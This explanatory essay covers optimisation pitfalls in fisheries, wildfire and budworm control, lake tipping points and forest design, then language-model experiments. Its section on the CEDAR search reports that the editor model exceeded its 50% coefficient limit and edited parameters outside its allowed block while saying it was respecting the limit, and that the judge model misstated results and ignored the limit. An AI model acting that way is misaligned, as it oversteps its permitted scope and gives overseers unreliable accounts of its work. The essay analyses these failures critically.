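Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, can search far more rules than an agency would propose. In an early example, *Pretty darn good control* (2023), a program managed a simulated fishery with three interacting variables. It did better than the standard rules of catching a fixed share of the stock or leaving a fixed amount in the water. Its policy resembled the second rule, but the amount it left depended on the abundance of the other species.

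The outcome depends heavily on how far ahead the program looks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares several methods in a logistic fishery and, to illustrate collapse, includes a short-sighted agent that harvests 50% more than the maximum sustainable yield each period. In the worked example, that agent would take 150 tonnes a year and wipe out a stock of 500 tonnes in under seven years.

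*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) compared harvest rules by how large and steady their catches were in simulations of walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta lakes. Walleye numbers depend on rare, very large generations of young. Each simulation lasted 1,000 years, and the manager saw only an imperfect survey of the stock. One score was the total catch. Another was the sum of each year's catch raised to the power 0.6, which penalizes uneven catches. For example, two years with a catch of 1 each score 2.0, while a catch of 2 followed by a year with none scores about 1.5.

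Very different fishing rules scored nearly the same on total catch. The best rule stopped fishing when the stock was low and took up to 63% of the stock when it was high. It yielded 253 kilograms per hectare over the 1,000 years. Taking a constant 13.2% a year yielded 237, and the two rules found by reinforcement learning yielded about 250. These differences were smaller than the typical variation between simulations. An optimizer that scores only total catch will still rank the best rule above the constant share, even though that rule's lead is small and it opens and closes the fishery abruptly.

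When the score penalized uneven catches, nearly every rule the researchers optimized settled close to a constant share of about 12%, and a constant share scored almost exactly as well as the best learned rule. The two goals conflict here, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues say, but holding the share constant reduces the catch by only about 6%.

The sacrifice was larger when only big, old fish counted towards the score, as they might for anglers who want trophies. One learning program used the average weight of the fish as well as the size of the stock. It learned to leave a large young generation alone until the fish had grown, usually for 8 to 15 years, and then to take as much as three quarters of the vulnerable fish in a year. Between these bursts it often closed the fishery. It scored 127, compared with 96 for the best of the other rules, which fished at fairly steady rates. Adding average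 weight made little difference to the total catch or to the score that penalized unevenness. In this case, though, it let the program raise its score by fishing in bursts, which the rules that used only the size of the stock did not do.

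## Forests and lakes managed to keep variation low

When a fishing agency guarantees a steady catch, the fish stock bears the full loss in every bad year. Managers of forests, lakes and rangelands often pursue stability for its own sake, aiming for no fires, no insect outbreaks and the same water quality every summer. In doing so, they risk a conflict between two kinds of stability.

### Staying steady and surviving shocks

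*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability, which is how quickly and smoothly a system returns to equilibrium, from resilience, which is how much change it can absorb and still persist. A machine that works in predictable conditions mainly needs stability, but a forest that will face droughts, fires and new pests needs resilience more.

Holling pictured the forces on a population as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. Near the bottom, the slope returns the population to equilibrium. If the population swings far enough up the side, it leaves through the gap and goes extinct. Stability depends on the slope near the bottom, while resilience depends on how wide the unbroken part of the bowl is and how high up the gap begins.

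The trout of Lake Michigan show how a steady catch can hide a loss of resilience. The yearly catch fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes, probably triggered the collapse, although very few lampreys were present at the time. Holling argued that decades of fishing had already made the trout vulnerable, and that without the lamprey some other surprise would have caused the collapse.

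Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, turned this idea into a general warning. They argue that when managers reduce a system's natural variation, it becomes less resilient, and outside disturbances then cause crises. Early success makes the problem worse, because the agency cuts research and monitoring to concentrate on efficient control, while businesses come to depend on the steady supply and press for even more control. Holling and Meffe recommend that managers keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. Their several examples show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

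### Putting out every fire

Fire agencies try to keep the area burned each year small. Crews can easily put out a mild fire but can do little against an intense one in hot, windy weather, so the policy removes mostly mild fires.

Dead wood that the suppressed fires would have burned stays on the ground, so later fires burn hotter and are harder to put out. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) distinguish this build-up from an immediate effect they call the suppression bias. Because of this bias, the fires that escape control are disproportionately severe even if no fuel accumulates.

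Suppose that mild fires would burn 900 hectares a year and severe ones 1,000. If crews prevent 90% of the mild burning and 20% of the severe burning, the total falls from 1,900 hectares to 890, but the severe share rises from 53% to 90%. An agency that counted only hectares would consider this a success, and in this example the severely burned area has also shrunk. But the forest has lost nearly all the mild fires that clear fuel without killing most of the trees.

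Kreider and colleagues measured the bias by simulating millions of fires with the same weather, fuel and ignition points under different firefighting policies. They scored severity from 0, for unburned land, to 3. Under maximum suppression, where crews reached each fire an hour after it started, average severity was 0.21 higher than with no suppression. Without suppression, 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario would raise severity by the same amount. On average, maximum suppression also more than doubled the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity.

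Suppression reduced the total area burned but made that area grow faster as the climate dried. The area doubled every 39 years with no suppression and every 14 years under maximum suppression. When the researchers increased fuel instead of dryness, it doubled every 94 years with no suppression and every 19 years under maximum suppression. Because the suppressed landscape starts with less area burned, it could still have less fire for decades. But its inhabitants would see conditions change more quickly, and most of the burning would come in rare, very large fires. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned under maximum suppression, compared with 4% under no suppression.

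The simulated pattern resembles the American record, in which crews contain 97% to 99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares and 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned. Protected areas, where crews tend to suppress fewer fires, burn less severely and more variably. This is consistent with the model, though protected areas may differ in other ways too. The simulation treats each fire as independent, so fuel left by suppressed fires never feeds later ones. Kreider and colleagues therefore think the model may underestimate the total effect of suppression.

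### Spraying the spruce budworm

The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce in North American forests. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979) describes its natural cycle in New Brunswick, Canada. For most of a 30- to 45-year cycle, budworms are so rare that surveyors can barely detect them. Then their numbers increase about a thousandfold in three or four years. The outbreak spreads over thousands of square kilometres and collapses after 7 to 16 years, often having killed much of the forest.

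The age of the trees determines whether a budworm outbreak can begin. In a young forest, each generation of budworms is smaller than the last, whatever their density. In a forest of intermediate age, birds and other enemies can hold a small population down. But each bird can eat only so many caterpillars, so if enough budworm moths fly in from elsewhere, the population grows faster than its enemies can reduce it. Once the forest is mature, even a small population multiplies until it destroys its food supply. Young trees then replace the dead ones, and the cycle starts again.

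The outbreaks also help preserve the mix of trees. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. During an outbreak, budworms kill mainly fir, so spruce and birch can recover. Holling therefore called the forest highly unstable and said this instability gave it enormous resilience.

By the early 1950s, New Brunswick's forest was mature and a budworm outbreak had begun. The province sprayed insecticide to keep the trees green and protect the forest industry. Spraying slowed the outbreak, but it also prevented the tree deaths that would have ended it. The forest remained mature enough to feed an outbreak, with a moderate number of budworms always present. Clark and colleagues point out that this state was not an equilibrium and lasted only as long as the spraying did. Resistant insects, mistakes in spraying or new legal limits could end it.

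In the early 1970s, after about two decades of spraying, the infestation spread widely across the region. Clark and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a simulation of 4.5 million hectares that followed the historical rules for spraying and logging. The simulated forest slowly deteriorated while the infestation persisted. Without spraying or logging, the same model produced the natural cycle of outbreaks.

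Insecticide may also weaken natural control of the budworm by killing birds or the insects they eat. When Clark and colleagues reduced predation in the model, the long quiet periods disappeared. The forest never matured, and budworm numbers rose and fell every 12 to 16 years.

A test in other regions makes the model more credible. Given the weather and forest of northwestern Ontario, it produced intense outbreaks about 60 years apart, as observed there. But New Brunswick had no comparable unsprayed forest, so it is impossible to tell from the history alone how the outbreak would have gone without insecticide. Records from a wider area give mixed support to the argument against spraying. According to *Changes in Spatiotemporal Patterns of 20th Century Spruce Budworm Outbreaks*, the outbreak of 1968 to 1988 in eastern Canada was the most severe of the century, affecting nearly half of the studied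 trees at its peak. That fits the argument better than the outbreak's duration, which was the shortest of the century.

### A lake with two stable states

Budworms in a forest of intermediate age can settle at either a low or a high density, depending on their initial density. Ecologists call these alternative stable states. A shallow lake that receives phosphorus from farms and sewage can have them too. Phosphorus feeds algae, which cloud the water. When the algae die, their decay uses up oxygen near the bottom, and the mud then releases stored phosphorus, which feeds more algae.

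A simple model of the phosphorus P in the water is

dP/dt = L − 0.52P + P²/(1 + P²).

L is the load, the amount that arrives each year, and 0.52P is the amount that flows out or sinks into the mud. The last term is the amount the mud releases, which is very small in clear water, rises steeply as the water becomes richer in nutrients, and then levels off. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Load L | Clear equilibrium | Tipping point | Turbid equilibrium | Sudden addition that tips a clear lake |
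|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | none | none | none |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 1.47 | already turbid |

As the load rises from 0.03 to 0.07, the water remains fairly clear, but the extra phosphorus needed to tip the lake out of its clear state falls by about three quarters. A storm that washed in 0.3 units would tip the lake at a load of 0.07 but not at 0.05. The clear state disappears at a load of about 0.074. Reducing the load back to 0.07 would not restore it, because the mud is now supplying phosphorus as well. The lake becomes clear again only if the load falls below about 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level that tipped it.

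Holling describes a similar change on cattle ranges in the western United States, where grazing and fire prevention allowed shrubs and trees to invade the grass. A 17-year experiment showed that once the trees were big and dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle didn't bring the grass back, and people had to remove the trees.

### Smoothing out the short term

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, tested what happens when managers reduce year-to-year variation in systems with such thresholds. They modeled a lake, a fish population and a grazed savanna, each with and without this reduction.

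The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. With a steady phosphorus load, the water stays clear below 1.47 grams per square metre per year. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between mud and water, and above 1.84 the lake is permanently turbid. A simulated sewage plant operator adjusted the plant's discharge slightly to counter recent shocks. This reduced variation over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer ones. As a result, the simulated lake left the clear state at lower average loads.

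Engineers call this a waterbed effect, because pushing down variation at some frequencies makes it rise at others. In linear control systems, where responses are proportional to causes, the sum of the logarithms of the variance across all frequencies stays constant. If fast and slow fluctuations cover equal ranges of frequency and each have a variance of 10, halving the fast variance to 5 doubles the slow variance to 20 and raises the total from 20 to 25. Ecosystems are not linear and no exact law covers them, but variation shifted in the same direction in the simulations.

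Slow variation is more dangerous because its effects have time to build up. Suppose the load in the simple lake alternates each year between 0.05 and 0.09, for an average of 0.07. Each low year largely undoes the effect of the high year before it, and the water stays clear. If the high years instead come in a row, phosphorus passes the tipping point of 0.40 after about nine years. The lake would then become turbid even if the load returned to its average.

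The fish population in the second model also collapsed at lower harvest rates when managers reduced short-term variation. In one version, they smoothed the environmental shocks and left the harvest rule alone, so the change in the timing of the shocks was enough to make the population more fragile. In another, they smoothed the catch, but this also raised the average catch slightly, which explains part of the extra risk.

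On the savanna, managers controlled woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady. Under this management, the grass disappeared at a lower number of cattle and woody plants took over, whereas without it the grass declined gradually as the number of cattle increased. When managers instead reduced slow variation and allowed more change from year to year, grass remained abundant at every cattle density tested.

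All three models have thresholds built in, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a limited family of models. The results therefore show how smoothing can endanger a system near a threshold, but not how many real systems are at risk. In these models, an optimizer scored on variation over a few years would improve its score by smoothing more, but the added risk would appear only over longer periods. Smoothing also suppresses the growing fluctuations that can warn of a nearby threshold.

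### A forest laid out for the expected fires

A system can also become fragile because its designer prepared too precisely for known risks. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, modelled a forest as a square grid where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards.

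When trees are placed at random, yield rises with density up to a critical point. Beyond it, most trees belong to one huge connected patch, and a single spark can burn them all. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always in the cell that would give the highest expected yield. This produced a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with small patches where sparks were likely and large ones where they were rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, trees still filled more than 90% of the cells after an average fire.

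Newman, Girvan and Farmer showed in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) that, in a continuous version of the model, the best patch size is proportional to the spark probability to the power −2/3. If sparks are eight times as common per hectare in the west of a forest as in the east, patches in the east should be four times as large. If the two halves of the forest are the same size, with 1-hectare patches in the west and 4-hectare patches in the east, the average fire burns 1.3 hectares. If the pattern of sparks reverses, perhaps because a new road brings campers to the east, the average fire in the same layout burns 3.7 hectares. A single tree growing in an eastern firebreak could join two patches and let 8 hectares burn.

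The layout works well for the distribution of sparks it was optimized for. It fails when sparks fall elsewhere, because the optimizer placed few firebreaks where sparks seemed unlikely. A randomly planted forest has a much lower yield at high density, but its losses don't depend on where the sparks fall, since no part of it is better protected than the rest.

Forests can gain some protection against very large fires with little loss of yield. Newman and colleagues changed the objective so that large losses counted more than in proportion to their size. In one version, losing half the forest was about 19 times as bad as losing a tenth, instead of five times. The new layout had smaller patches where fires were rare. Yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, and an even more risk-averse objective gave 0.888. Newman and colleagues expect these layouts to withstand misplaced sparks and broken firebreaks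 better too, but they didn't test this.

The model is better evidence about optimization than about forests. Carlson and Doyle say that it is at best remotely connected with real forest management, and its predicted fire sizes don't match those of real forests. In the version by Newman and colleagues, fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, whereas in real forests they are only about three times as rare.

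### When suppression is worth the risk

Fire suppression often protects lives and homes, and leaving fires alone can be unacceptable even if it makes the forest more resilient. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports simulations of a Mediterranean landscape in which strong active firefighting reduced the area burned, the usual measure of success, by up to about 89%. Kreider and colleagues accept that crews need to put out fires near buildings. Away from buildings, they suggest letting mild fires burn and concentrating on more intense ones that crews can still control. In their model, this policy reduced the proportion of high-severity burning by about 15% to 17% compared with no suppression. But it would also produce more frequent light smoke, and it isn't always safe or practical.

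The case for protecting trees from budworms is similar. Defoliation can kill 33% to 99% of the balsam fir in a stand, according to *Pairing Spruce Budworm Control and Minimal Understory Perturbations*. A town that depends on a sawmill may not survive until the forest grows back. Managers still spray from the air, now with microbial insecticides. *Cost-Effective Monitoring of Spruce Budworm Larvae* (Rhainds and Therrien, 2025) describes how managers choose where to spray, using maps of defoliation and a threshold of 20 overwintering larvae per branch. Targeted spraying leaves more of the landscape to its natural cycle than blanket spraying would, but the basic problem remains if the surviving forest continues to mature.

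Not every system has a threshold. Holling admitted that the examples in the 1973 paper were a biased sample and that some heavily disturbed systems had recovered fully, mostly where species could move back in from outside. Several lakes gradually improved after towns diverted their sewage. In the simple lake model, the two stable states exist only because phosphorus leaves the water slowly. If the removal rate were above about 0.65 instead of 0.52, each load would have only one equilibrium. Smoothing the load could still make slow fluctuations larger, but the lake would clear after any run of bad years once the load returned to normal.

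## A language-model search asked to grow population and spare resources

A program allowed to edit a lake model can set how fast phosphorus leaves the water, a rate that a lake manager can't simply choose. In *CEDAR*, Tian (2026), of Sakana AI in Tokyo, gave language models this kind of freedom over a simulated world, along with conflicting goals.

### Forrester's world model

The simulated world is *World Dynamics*, which Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1971. It follows five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, natural resources, pollution, capital, and the share of capital in agriculture. Resources start at 900 billion units and never regrow. Each person uses 1 unit a year at a living standard of 1, and 4 units a year at a living standard of 10 or above. Each person also causes more pollution as capital per person rises. Pollution, crowding and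 hunger lower the birth rate and raise the death rate.

Wolfram's *World2* notes that many people have reproduced the model because Forrester printed all of it. Its value for policy is disputed. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and a colleague, Dennis Meadows, generally overstated how appropriate it was. But a model that forecasts poorly can still be useful for studying conflicting goals.

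Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, showed how these conflicts arise. In the standard run of his model, population stops rising around 2020 as resources run short. Cutting resource use by 75% from 1970 removes that limit, and for decades the cut looks like a success. But population and capital keep growing until pollution becomes the limit. Population peaks in 2030 and falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. In a related run that also increases investment, halving pollution delays the collapse by 20 years, but the population is 25% larger when the collapse comes.

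Forrester found a stable future. It required 40% less capital accumulation, 50% fewer births, 50% less pollution and 20% less food production than the model would otherwise generate under the same conditions. Quality of life rose by about half, but population and the economy stopped growing.

### How the search worked

Tian translated the model into Python. One call to a language model, the editor, rewrites part of the program. After the new version runs, another call, the judge, reads the goal, the program and the results, then gives a score and a written analysis. A tree search selects which version to edit next, so the editor can build on a promising version or go back to an earlier one. Each search produced up to 100 new versions, took about half an hour and cost $10 to $50. Tian ran it with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

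The goal was to increase population as much as possible, deplete resources and accumulate pollution as slowly as possible, and find the best trade-off among the three. Tian told the models to change only the coefficients in one block of the program, and none by more than 50%.

All three aims are open-ended, and so was the scoring. A score of 8 to 10 meant that a version met most of the requirements, but the judge could give more than 10, or even more than 20, to versions that exceeded them. The maximum score rose by 2.5 points with each further edit in a chain. When choosing what to edit next, the search also gave a version 2 extra points for every edit that separated it from the original. A version that already met the goal therefore served as a starting point for further edits. For each edit, the editor received one of eight strategies at random. One called for small adjustments, but others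 called for bold or high-impact changes.

### One goal at a time

Tian also ran the search with one goal at a time. Optimizing only for population growth raised population above the original but worsened resources and pollution. Optimizing only for slower resource depletion left more resources but worsened population and pollution. Tian concludes that the published model had already reached a kind of Pareto frontier.

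Single-goal runs can help reveal conflicts, but these runs don't establish that the original was on a frontier. A search scored only on population isn't rewarded for protecting resources, even where it could do so with little loss of population. It would rank an edit that adds a million people and wastes resources above one that adds slightly fewer people and saves resources.

Whether the original world lies on a frontier also depends on which changes the search can make. With its coefficients and starting values fixed, the model has only one outcome. Editing the coefficients lets the search reach many others, some of which were better on all three goals.

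### All three goals together

With both language models, the joint search improved population, resources and pollution over the original. Tian prints the editor's and judge's responses along the path to the best version in one search. They give these figures for 2100, in billions:

| Version | Population | Resources left | Pollution | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7 | 278 | 9.3 | 3.25 |
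| First edit | 5.46 | 263 | 14.3 | 6.75 |
| Second edit | 7.0 | 200 | near zero | 9.25 |
| Third edit | 5.35 | 577 | 1.24 | 11.75 |
| Fourth edit | 10.47 | 365 | 2.13 | 13.25 |
| Fifth edit | 10.57 | 720 | 3.6 | highest in the search |

The final world has 2.9 times the population of the original, uses 71% less of its resources and has 61% less pollution. Along the way, however, the first edit increased population at the expense of both other goals. The fourth nearly doubled population but cut remaining resources by 37% and raised pollution by 72%.

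The judge misread some of the results, so its scores are not a reliable guide to how much of one goal was worth giving up for another. It reported that the second edit left 78% of resources, but 200 billion out of 900 billion is 22%. It reported 59% remaining after the fourth edit, when the correct figure is 41%, and called this the best preservation in the search, although the previous version had kept 64%. Tian's summary of the path repeats both wrong percentages.

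The editor and judge also got the pollution clean-up wrong in the same way. In the model, the amount absorbed each year is the pollution divided by an absorption time, so a longer time means slower clean-up. From the second edit on, the editor proposed longer times to speed up the clean-up, and the judge praised the final version for the same reason. Pollution fell anyway, mainly because other edits had cut emissions so much. Tian warns that using the same class of model as editor and judge risks circularity, and that the written explanations have not been verified as accounts of what caused the results. A program that calculated the three totals directly would have avoided the percentage errors, but someone would still have had to decide how to weigh the goals.

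The best version found with Claude favoured population, while the one found with GPT-5.1 favoured resources. Both fit an instruction to seek "the best trade-off", which leaves open how to weigh people against resources. Some of the difference may be chance, since Tian reports trends and makes no tight statistical claims. The detailed experiments also cover only two systems, and the experiments on the other tested how well the search could reproduce a given population record.

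### Whether the search kept to the 50% limit

The 50% limit in Tian's instruction could apply to the total change from the original or to each edit separately. A coefficient of 4 could fall no lower than 2 if the limit applies to the total change, but five edits could reduce it to 0.125 if the limit applies to each edit. The final version, as the judge describes it, breaks the limit either way.

| Largest value in the model's table | Original | Furthest allowed in total | Furthest allowed over five edits | Reported final value |
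|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource use per person | 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Pollution per person | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| Capital multiplier | 3 | 4.5 | 22.8 | 81 |

The editor's plans included single-step changes larger than 50%, such as cutting the resource-use coefficients by 75% and the pollution coefficients by 90% in the fourth edit. For the first edit, the editor wrote that it was respecting the limit but also proposed changing the death rate and the rate at which capital wears out, which are outside the block it was allowed to edit.

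These values come from the language models' descriptions, and Tian doesn't print the edited programs, but the simulated results provide a separate check. Each year the world gains capital equal to 0.05 times its population times the capital multiplier, and loses 2.5% of its existing capital. Capital therefore can't exceed twice the largest population times the largest multiplier. With 10.47 billion people and a multiplier of 4.5, the maximum is about 94 billion units. The judge reported 453 billion after the fourth edit. Even if the editor had also raised the 0.05 rate by 50% and halved the 2.5% rate, the maximum would be about 283 billion. The total changes must have exceeded the limit, unless the population had been much larger before 2100.

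The exact size of the changes is less certain because the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. 10.57 billion people each using 0.078 units a year would use about 165 billion units over 200 years, but the judge reported 180 billion.

The goal given to the judge included the 50% limit, yet its printed responses praised the large cuts and never mentioned the limit. According to Tian, the search discards an edit if repeated attempts fail to respect the constraints, but that procedure evidently missed these cuts. A few lines of code comparing each coefficient with its original value would have caught them.

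### Changing the constraints

In the feeding example, a manager who chooses the amount of feed can at best move along a fixed frontier between abundance and stability. Changing the 1.2 in the stability formula to 2.5 moves the frontier and removes the conflict in the model. But that number describes how the herd and the land respond to feed, so editing it doesn't change the real response.

Tian's search mainly made the second kind of change. In the original model, 10 billion people at the highest living standard would use 40 billion units of resources a year and exhaust the full stock in less than 23 years. If each person used 0.078 units a year instead, the same stock would last more than 1,100 years. Growing the population and sparing resources no longer conflict much in that world, because each person uses so little.

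The edits also change the simulated past, because the tables they alter apply from 1900, whereas Forrester's policies began in 1970. By then the original world had already used about 123 billion units of resources. A manager who started in 1970 and wanted to leave 720 billion units in 2100 could use only 57 billion over those 130 years.

In the mid-1970s, de Jong and Dercksen set up the same model so that making changes used up economic output. From 1970 to 2100, their optimizer divided industrial and service output among birth control, reinvestment, pollution control and resource protection. Output spent on these could not be consumed, which lowered quality of life. Resource protection had diminishing returns, because spending a share u of output on it multiplied resource use by e^(−3.5u). Spending 10% of output cut resource use by 30%, and spending 20% cut it by 50%. At least 19.8% had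 to be reinvested, so spending all the rest on protection would cut resource use by only 94% and leave nothing to consume. The final version in Tian's search cut the highest rate of resource use by 98% without diverting any output.

De Jong and Dercksen also wrote their trade-offs into a formula. It summed population times quality of life over the whole period, then added terms for the state of the world in 2100. In those final terms, one more person counted as much as about 21 more units of resources or 20 fewer units of pollution. People can dispute such a formula. When Burns and Malone (1974) optimized the same model in *Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model of the World*, another engineer questioned their criterion. In Tian's search, the judge decided how much each goal counted, and the weighting could change from one version to the next.

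Optimizers can also exploit gaps in a model, whether or not changes are penalized. De Jong and Dercksen first tested their methods on a simplified version of Forrester's model that replaced his tables with straight lines. It matched the standard run quite well, but above a living standard of 1.625 its formula for deaths gave negative values, which would have added people. This flaw didn't show up in the standard run, but it strongly affected the optimal policy.

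Tian's search entered a similarly untested range. Forrester's pollution table ends at 5 units of capital per person, and the program keeps pollution per person constant beyond that. In 2100, the original world has about 1.6 units per person and the world after the fourth edit has 43, so most of the extra capital adds no pollution. The conflict between growth and pollution may therefore seem weaker than it would in a model designed for that range.

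People can sometimes change the constraints of a real system. Cleaner factories lower pollution per person, and diverting sewage reduces the phosphorus that enters a lake. Tian's method could help identify which such changes would matter most. A plan would need a start date, a cost and a realistic limit for each change. The final world would also need testing against droughts, failed harvests or other shocks, since Tian scored the versions on undisturbed runs that ended in 2100.

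## Language-model agents sharing a reserve or balancing two needs

Unlike Tian's search, which could rewrite the rules of its simulated world, an agent acting inside a world has to take the rules as they are. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a small electricity network with a shared reserve and told each one to keep its own supply going.

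### Four households and one reserve

In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) acted as four households for 24 rounds, each consisting of a day and a night. A household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare energy by day, which it can save in its own battery or give in part to the shared reserve. It needs 10 kWh at night, so it is 2.75 kWh short even if it saves its whole surplus. It can draw the rest from the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The grid supplies anything still missing, at a high price.

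The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It refills each day by the same logistic rule as the fish stock, so the refill is largest when the reserve is half full. Heavy use and deep discharge wear down its capacity. If the households request more than the reserve contains, each gets the same fraction of its request.

Each agent was told to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasted. The agents were warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, "including you", but they were not told to preserve the reserve or cooperate. They couldn't communicate and didn't know how many rounds there would be. Each agent saw the current state of the reserve and of its own battery, but no record of earlier rounds.

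The demand-to-replacement ratio is the 11 kWh that the four households are short of each night, divided by the most that the reserve can regain in a day. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and varied the maximum refill, using 13.75 kWh for a ratio of 0.8 and 9.17 kWh for a ratio of 1.2. The households can draw everything they lack indefinitely if the ratio is below 1, and modest restraint is enough if it is above 1. At 1.2, the reserve would hold roughly steady if each household cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night. The agents had enough information to do this, because they could see the expected refill every day, and the reserve would not shrink if no household drew more than a quarter of it.

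### Depletion above the threshold

The main score, called the shortfall here, is based on how far the reserve was below half its capacity at the end of each night, as a fraction of that half. If half the capacity is 30 kWh, a reserve of 20 kWh is a shortfall of one third. Nights that end with the reserve above half count as zero. The score is the average over all nights in a run, and each figure below is an average of ten runs.

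| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Ratio 1.2, more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |
| Ratio 1.2, faster refill and higher demand | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

For every model, the best run at 1.1 had a larger shortfall than the worst run at 1.0. The reserve became practically empty in 29 of the 30 ordinary runs at 1.2, and an empty reserve can't refill without contributions. In these runs, the households bought at least 93% of their grid energy in the last 12 rounds. By protecting their early supply, the agents had left themselves with less later.

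Current service and the health of the reserve therefore conflict once the ratio rises above about 1. Trials at only 0.8 and 1.0 would not have revealed this, because both do well at those ratios.

Those trials would also have given a misleading picture of the agents. Suppose that every household saves its whole surplus, switches nothing off, and draws exactly what it still lacks. Under the published equations, this rule keeps the reserve at least half full for all 24 rounds at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0. It produces a shortfall of about 0.355 at 1.1 and about 0.58 at 1.2, where it empties the reserve in round 14. Grok's agents had average shortfalls of 0.355 at 1.1 and 0.576 at 1.2, where they first emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average. Their success at the lower ratios is no evidence that they were conserving anything, because taking whatever they lacked was sustainable at those ratios.

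Once the reserve was empty, the four households were 11 kWh short every night, or 110 kWh over the last ten rounds. Grok's agents bought only about 28 kWh from the grid in a whole run, so they must have covered most of the rest by using less electricity. These cuts were far larger than the ones that could have saved the reserve, but they came too late. GPT's agents requested slightly less than Grok's over the first 12 rounds, and their reserve lasted until about round 20. Gemini's agents requested the most, but their reserve lasted until about round 17, probably because they added some of their daytime surplus to it.

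More reasoning greatly reduced Gemini's shortfall but made no reliable difference for the other two models. To test whether slow recovery explained the depletion, the researchers made the reserve refill faster and raised demand as well, keeping the ratio at 1.2. All three models had even larger shortfalls, so slow recovery didn't explain the depletion.

### Discounting as a cause of depletion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two calculated benchmarks. In the planner benchmark, one decision-maker chooses a policy for all four households to maximize their total service. In the open-access benchmark, each household chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do. Both benchmarks multiply the value of service t rounds ahead by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Service ten rounds ahead counts about 60% as much as service in the current round if γ is 0.95,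 and about 35% as much if γ is 0.90.

The planner had no shortfall at any of the four main ratios, so the depletion was avoidable. The result under open access depended on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Shortfall at 1.1 | Shortfall at 1.2 | Shortfall at 1.2, faster refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
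| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish households preserve the reserve if they give enough weight to the future, but drain it if they give slightly less. In the benchmarks, switching off a kilowatt-hour of use costs half as much as buying one from the grid, so switching one off now to avoid buying one t rounds later is worthwhile only if γ^t is more than one half, where γ is the household's discount factor. That is true up to 13 rounds ahead when γ is 0.95, but only up to 6 when it is 0.90. If the reserve will run dry in round 14, a household with a factor of 0.95 has reason to save from the start, while one with 0.90 would wait until about round 8. This is a simplification, because energy left in the reserve also affects later refills, and the other households can take it.

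An instruction to keep a service going can sound like a commitment to the long term without settling how much the long term counts. The prompt called for continued service but didn't specify how much a blackout tonight matters compared with one 20 rounds from now. The discount factor sets that weight, much as k did for abundance and stability in the feeding example.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved "like impatient optimisers". They don't claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models, and they note that poor planning, a partial grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. At ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, the open-access shortfalls for a discount factor of 0.90 are almost identical to those from the rule of drawing whatever is lacking. A match with that benchmark therefore isn't enough to tell whether an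 agent discounts the future by 10% a round or ignores it completely.

The faster-refill runs help to distinguish them. In those runs, households with a discount factor of 0.90 mostly preserve the reserve, probably because shortages would arrive sooner and saved energy grows back faster. The models did not preserve it, and their shortfalls of 0.63 to 0.72 are more than three times the benchmark's 0.193. Drawing whatever is lacking would give about 0.7. A lower discount factor might also fit, but the published series stops at 0.90. For Grok at least, the simpler explanation is that it considers only tonight.

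The benchmarks assume that each household contributes, requests and switches off fixed fractions, which it can't change as the reserve shrinks. The open-access solution is approximate, and both calculations assume that the rounds continue forever, whereas the runs stopped after 24.

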